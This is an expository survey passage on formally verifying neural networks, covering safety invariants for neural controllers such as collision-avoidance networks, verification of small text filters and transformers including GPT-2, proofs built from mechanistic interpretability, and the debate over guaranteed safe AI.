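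The analysis can lose precision when one tool passes its results to the other. Suppose the network can return only move 1 or move 7. An analyser that stores one interval per variable has to record "1 to 7", which includes five moves that the network never makes, and one of them might hit a wall. Crab therefore had to use an abstraction that can store several separate ranges. Looking up every possible cell individually solved a similar problem with reading the map.

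Christakis and colleagues made the task harder by letting the program ignore the network's choice at random, except near obstacles. With two possibilities in each of 50 passes, one starting cell can lead to up to 2⁵⁰ paths, about 10¹⁵. Unrolling all the passes would require at least 6,400 ReLUs, and they considered bounded model checking intractable for this program. When the networks were well trained and the program never ignored them within three cells of an obstacle, their analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing from the vast majority of starting cells on three maps.

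### Invariants: one step instead of many

A proof for unlimited time needs a set of states that the system never leaves. Such an inductive invariant meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. From any state in the set, one step leads to another state in the set.
3. It contains no bad state.

For the cart without delay, the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant. The first and third conditions obviously hold, and the second is an ordinary input-output property that if x is between −1 and 1, so is x + u. Proving this takes only one copy of the network, with its two ReLUs, however long the cart runs. Intervals give [−1.5, 1.5], which is too wide, but the zonotope gives [−0.75, 0.75], which is enough. Set-based analysis can thus find a proof for all time by chance, whenever the set after a step fits inside the set before it.

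The safety certificates in VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark lead to queries of this general kind, which the tools can answer without modeling time.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, take the invariant from control theory. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists all the actions that are safe in each state without choosing one. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations only under conditions on distance and speed. An engineer proves with a theorem prover that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. VerSAILLE then derives the property that the network has to meet:

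the state is in the invariant implies the envelope permits the network's action.

If a verifier proves this, the safety proof for the envelope also covers the network. The proof still depends on the equations of motion being right.

These conditions usually contain polynomials, because stopping distances grow with the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, therefore starts by enclosing each polynomial between linear pieces and dividing the problem into linear queries. The network verifier nnenum then solves these queries. Where it finds a possible violation, it returns the whole region of inputs around it on which the network is linear. Finally, the SMT solver Z3 checks the original polynomials within that region. This query is small because it involves only the network's few inputs and none of its hidden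 neurons. For the collision avoidance networks, a straightforward rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

### Vertical collision avoidance for unlimited time

Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to vertical collision avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, 270 in all. They used an envelope and an invariant that other researchers had published, and assumed that the intruder flies level. The check covers relative heights up to 8,000 feet, climb rates up to 100 feet per second and times to a near collision between 6 and 40 seconds. It leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict". Each previous advisory has its own network:

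| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Regions with violations | First violation found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | – | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
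| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

In one violation, the network's advice to the pilot switches from a climb to a strong descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Checking the unsafe cases took hours because the tool listed every region with a violation instead of stopping at the first. Engineers could use such a list to retrain the network or switch to a backup controller in those regions.

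The proof for "do not climb" depended on the exact polynomial check, because the linear pieces alone produced false alarms. Both safe results also hold only if the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues searched cases where the intruder climbs or descends, they found violations for these two networks as well.

The ARCH-COMP version of the problem covers starting heights within a range of four feet, four climb rates and ten steps, and the tools took less than half a second per case. Its networks are smaller, so the times are not directly comparable. But minutes or hours of computation are modest for a result that removes the time limit and covers nearly the whole range of heights and speeds. The largest networks verified in this way so far have 270 ReLUs, fewer than the 300 in a single ACAS Xu network.

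### Learning the invariant

If no published invariant exists, a computer can search for one. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues do this for hardware designs in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, where a neural network serves as the proof that a design is correct. The network gives every state a number, and states at or below a threshold form the invariant. Inside the invariant, the number also serves as a rank, which never rises and must fall at each state that a violating run would visit infinitely often. Because the rank cannot fall forever, no violating run exists.

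One of their examples is a counter that must keep one signal on until the count reaches 60, when a second signal comes on. The starting state can have rank 61, the next state rank 60, and so on.

The search alternates between a solver, which chooses weights that satisfy the conditions on a sample of steps, and a bounded model checker, which looks for any single step that violates them. If the checker finds one, the tool adds it to the sample and the solver tries again. If no weights fit the sample, the tool enlarges the network. The networks learned along the way can be wrong without making the method unsound, because soundness depends only on the final check.

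Giacobbe and colleagues tested 634 tasks against leading hardware model checkers. On tasks that combine safety and liveness, their method was faster than the best competitor on 61% and at least 100 times as fast on 43%. On pure safety tasks, it matched the best tools, and every approach finished 80% of these tasks within a second. The results show that learned certificates can work on digital circuits. They are weaker evidence for physical controllers, whose states are real numbers and whose one-step check contains a second network.

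### Heap invariants and controller invariants

A programmer who writes a red-black tree class already knows the five conditions that make up its invariant and only has to state them in repOk. A trained controller isn't designed around such an invariant. For collision avoidance, earlier research provides an envelope, and whiRL 2.0 finds some invariants semi-automatically, but in other fields an expert or a search program has to find one from scratch.

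A failed check is also harder to interpret. If a controller violates a proposed invariant, the controller may be unsafe or the invariant may be the wrong one, whereas a method that removes a node from a valid tree and leaves an invalid one almost certainly has a bug. For the cart with delay, the invariant "the current position is within 2" fails the check even though the cart is safe. The check passes if the invariant also requires the next position to be within 2.

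Checking an invariant can prove more about controllers than about trees. TACO also examines one method call at a time, but trees can have any number of nodes, so it can check them only up to some scope. A controller's state has a fixed number of values, such as the three in vertical collision avoidance plus the previous advisory. A single check can therefore cover every state in the invariant, without a bound on size or time.

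## Language models: text filters and transformers

An engineer can state a rule about a controller's inputs directly because they are distances and speeds. Rules about text usually concern meaning, which has no formula, so researchers have to replace meaning with a set of numbers before they can verify anything about language.

### A text filter with 128 ReLUs

VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark contains two small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to answer that question truthfully. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot's bad advice could do harm. The benchmark's creators built each property in four steps:

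1. Take a sentence that the filter should detect.
2. Generate variants of it with typing errors, with changed words, and with new wording from a language model called Vicuna.
3. Turn each variant into 30 numbers, called its embedding, with a separate model, Sentence-BERT.
4. For each of the 30 numbers, record the lowest and highest value among the variants. These ranges form a box.

The property holds if the filter detects every point in the box. Each filter has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of 4,226 parameters. The next table breaks down the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues.

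| Tool | Properties proved | Properties refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 |

Of the 1,080 properties, 61% turned out to be false. Without splitting, SuperSimple found every counterexample but fewer than half of the proofs.

### What the proof leaves out

A counterexample in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers a new paraphrase only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out that the method assumes sentences with similar meanings have embeddings close together. They conclude that anyone who verifies text classifiers must also measure the embedding's errors.

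A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. If the variants lie along a diagonal, the box around them includes two empty corners where such sentences may lie. In 30 dimensions, nearly all of a box's volume is in its corners. The largest ball that fits inside a 30-dimensional cube fills about one part in 50 trillion of it. An earlier paper from the same group, *ANTONIO* (2023), recommends tighter boxes, made by rotating them, grouping similar sentences or reducing the number of dimensions.

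All 1,080 properties require the filter to detect something. A filter that flagged every message would satisfy all of them, so measuring false alarms requires a separate test.

### Why attention is harder to verify

Sentence-BERT, which the proofs leave out, is a transformer. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and its attention layers let each token collect information from the others. Every token has a query q, a key k and a value v, all computed from its current numbers. For a token with query q, the layer calculates

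```
score:   a_j = q · k_j
weight:  s_j = exp(a_j) / (exp(a_1) + … + exp(a_n))
output:  s_1 · v_1 + … + s_n · v_n
```

Most models also divide the scores by a constant. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A ReLU network multiplies its variables only by fixed weights. In attention, the queries, keys and values all depend on the input, so the first and third lines multiply variables by each other. Fixing the phase of every ReLU therefore no longer turns the problem into a linear program. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

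### Linear limits for a product

If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then (1 + x)(1 + y) and (1 − x)(1 − y) are never negative. Multiplying them out gives two lower limits:

xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1.

The products (1 + x)(1 − y) and (1 − x)(1 + y) give two upper limits in the same way:

xy ≤ x − y + 1 and xy ≤ y − x + 1.

At x = y = 0, where the product is 0, these limits allow any value from −1 to 1. If each range extends a distance r on either side of its midpoint, the error at the midpoint is r² in each direction. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, so splitting still helps.

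The limits also ignore any link between the two factors. If x and y are the same number, the product is a square and cannot be negative, but the limits still allow −1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep this link by describing each set with polynomials instead of linear expressions, which keeps the product of a query and a key exact. On the first layer of a small transformer, they proved which token receives the most attention in, on average, about 28 percentage points more cases than CROWN did. But multiplying two sets with 1,000 terms each gives a million terms, so in deeper networks the method has to merge the smallest terms.

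### Linear limits for softmax

Bound propagation usually treats softmax as an exponential followed by a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential curves upwards, so a tangent gives a lower bound and a straight line between the end points gives an upper one. For a score a between −1 and 1, the tangent at 0 is 1 + a and the upper line is about 1.18a + 1.54. At a = 0, the true value is 1 and the bounds are 1 and 1.54. The reciprocal has a similar shape and is bounded in the same way, and each step adds error.

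Suppose a token attends to three tokens with fixed values 1, 2 and 3, and each score can be anything from 0 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.155 and 0.576. The upper limit on the output depends on how much the verifier knows about the weights:

| Method | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| A separate range for each weight | 3.46 |
| The same ranges, with weights that add up to 1 | 2.42 |
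| Exact maximum | 2.36 |

The first limit is too high, since no average of 1, 2 and 3 can exceed 3. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value, so at the maximum, every token whose value is above the average has the highest permitted score and every token whose value is below it has the lowest. This leaves two arrangements to check. Raising only the score of the 3 gives 2.36, which is the exact maximum, and raising the scores of both the 2 and the 3 gives 2.27.

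*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) replaces CROWN's softmax bounds with an exact solver. In attention networks that classify small pictures of clothing, this raised the share of images proved robust to changes of up to 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. The rest were either vulnerable or undecided. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) reports that zonotopes also handle softmax imprecisely. A more expressive kind exists, but computing its bounds has so far required a mixed-integer solver, which can take exponential time.

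### Complexity

A transformer whose attention contributes nothing can be an ordinary ReLU network, apart from its normalisation steps. Verifying transformers is therefore at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks, which is NP-complete. If text length and numerical precision are fixed, the problem is also in NP, as it is for quantised networks, because a counterexample is short and quick to check.

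This argument fails for properties that cover texts of any length, since the shortest counterexample could be enormous. A model that generates text also feeds each new token back into its input. This creates a loop like the one in the ReLU controllers, for which verification is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps.

### How large a transformer?

VNN-COMP's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. To simplify them, their creators replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses only constants after training. Each of an image's 3,072 values may change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds each.

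In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLUs and 138 million parameters. The two benchmarks are not equally hard, because some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change and the transformer benchmark leaves out the easiest images. Even so, α,β-CROWN could verify a network almost 2,000 times as large, so the number of parameters cannot be the main obstacle.

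Zhang and colleagues applied verification to much larger language models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They believe they are the first to verify a model of 124 million parameters from input to output. Their method approximates all the layers up to a given point with one linear function and adds a margin for the error. They have a formula for a margin that is always large enough, but in practice they use a smaller one, which they get by measuring the error on samples and, for GPT-2, doubling it. Samples can miss the worst input, so results that span several layers are closer to thorough tests than to proofs. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

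On GPT-2 medium, the method certified 41% of the cases and took about 45 minutes per input. Attacks found no violation in 91% of the cases, so the property could hold in more than twice as many as the method certified. NeuralSAT's developers have also proposed ZonoGPT, an abstraction for large GPT models, so larger models than these may soon be verified.

Each number in a token's embedding is allowed to change by only 0.001 or 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token. No other sentence lies within that range, so the result does not cover word changes.

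Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, target changes that people might really make, such as replacing words with synonyms. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, cover such changes by enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex set. For ten words with five choices each, these sets together cover 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, sentences. Ladner and Althoff say verifiers cannot yet carry such a set through a complete language model. Better verifiers would often find counterexamples, because in Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time.

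Memory also limits bound propagation, which stores coefficients linking neurons to inputs. GPT-2 small represents each token by 768 numbers and has 3,072 hidden neurons per token in each block. For 20 tokens, linking one block's hidden neurons to the inputs takes 944 million coefficients, or 3.8 GB, for the lower bounds alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard implementations need all the matrices of these coefficients on a single graphics processor. They divide the matrices among several processors by adapting two techniques used to train large models.

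### Proofs based on how a network works

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by what its parts compute. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with little computation.

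Gross and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer that find the largest of several numbers. If there are four numbers with 64 possible values each, a proof that uses no understanding of how the model works has to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which gives the exact accuracy.

Suppose a researcher discovers that the model gives larger numbers higher attention scores and then copies the number with the most attention. In the simplest case, the proof only has to compare the scores of 64² = 4,096 pairs of values. If the larger number's score is always higher by at least 5, softmax gives the largest of the four numbers at least 98% of the weight. A second check must show that the model copies this number correctly even if the other 2% has the worst possible effect. This proof is much shorter, but because it assumes the worst case, the accuracy it guarantees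 can be lower than the model's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better allows more efficient proofs. They could not shorten the part about copying by much, and the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights into the models. Their main obstacle was small errors that the explanation did not cover. The proof has to allow for all of these errors adding up in the most harmful way, so the problem is likely to grow with the number of layers.

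Proofs can also be used to test existing explanations. Earlier research had identified two attention heads (separate attention units) in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They proved that when the embeddings could change by 0.0005, one head's strongest attention stayed on the same token in every sentence. For the other head, they could prove this for only one sentence. These results concern only the first layer, so they do not depend on the sampled margin.

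To explain larger models, researchers often use a simpler stand-in network that imitates part of a layer. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far such stand-ins can differ from the original. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature remained among the strongest when the wording changed. They checked each layer separately, on sets built from observed sentences, so these results do not combine into a proof for the whole model.

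### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose much broader proofs for advanced AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. VerSAILLE has the same structure on a small scale, with equations of motion as the world model, a control envelope as the specification and a network verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already demands high safety standards for critical infrastructure. They want developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability to bear the burden of showing that those systems are safe.

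The usual objection to verifying language models is that nobody can write down the properties that matter most. For example, "do not give harmful medical advice" has no definition in terms of a model's outputs. In safeNLP, "has the same meaning" had to be replaced with "lies in the same box", so the proofs apply only to boxes. World models raise a similar problem because they leave things out. The proofs for vertical collision avoidance no longer held once the intruder could climb or descend, and a model of how people respond to a chatbot would leave out far more.

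Supporters can reply that a specification does not have to define good behaviour completely. A control envelope, for example, does not describe good flying, and the proof is still correct if the envelope forbids some safe actions as well as the dangerous ones. This reply is good where the danger can be measured, as with distance or speed, but much weaker where the harm depends on what a text means.

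It may also be enough to verify a small filter instead of the whole model. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues suggest using verified filters as guardrails at several points in a larger system. The size of the language model then no longer affects verification, but a filter like those in safeNLP still depends on an unverified embedding model. Dalrymple and colleagues claim only that research could plausibly lead to satisfactory guarantees, and that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive.
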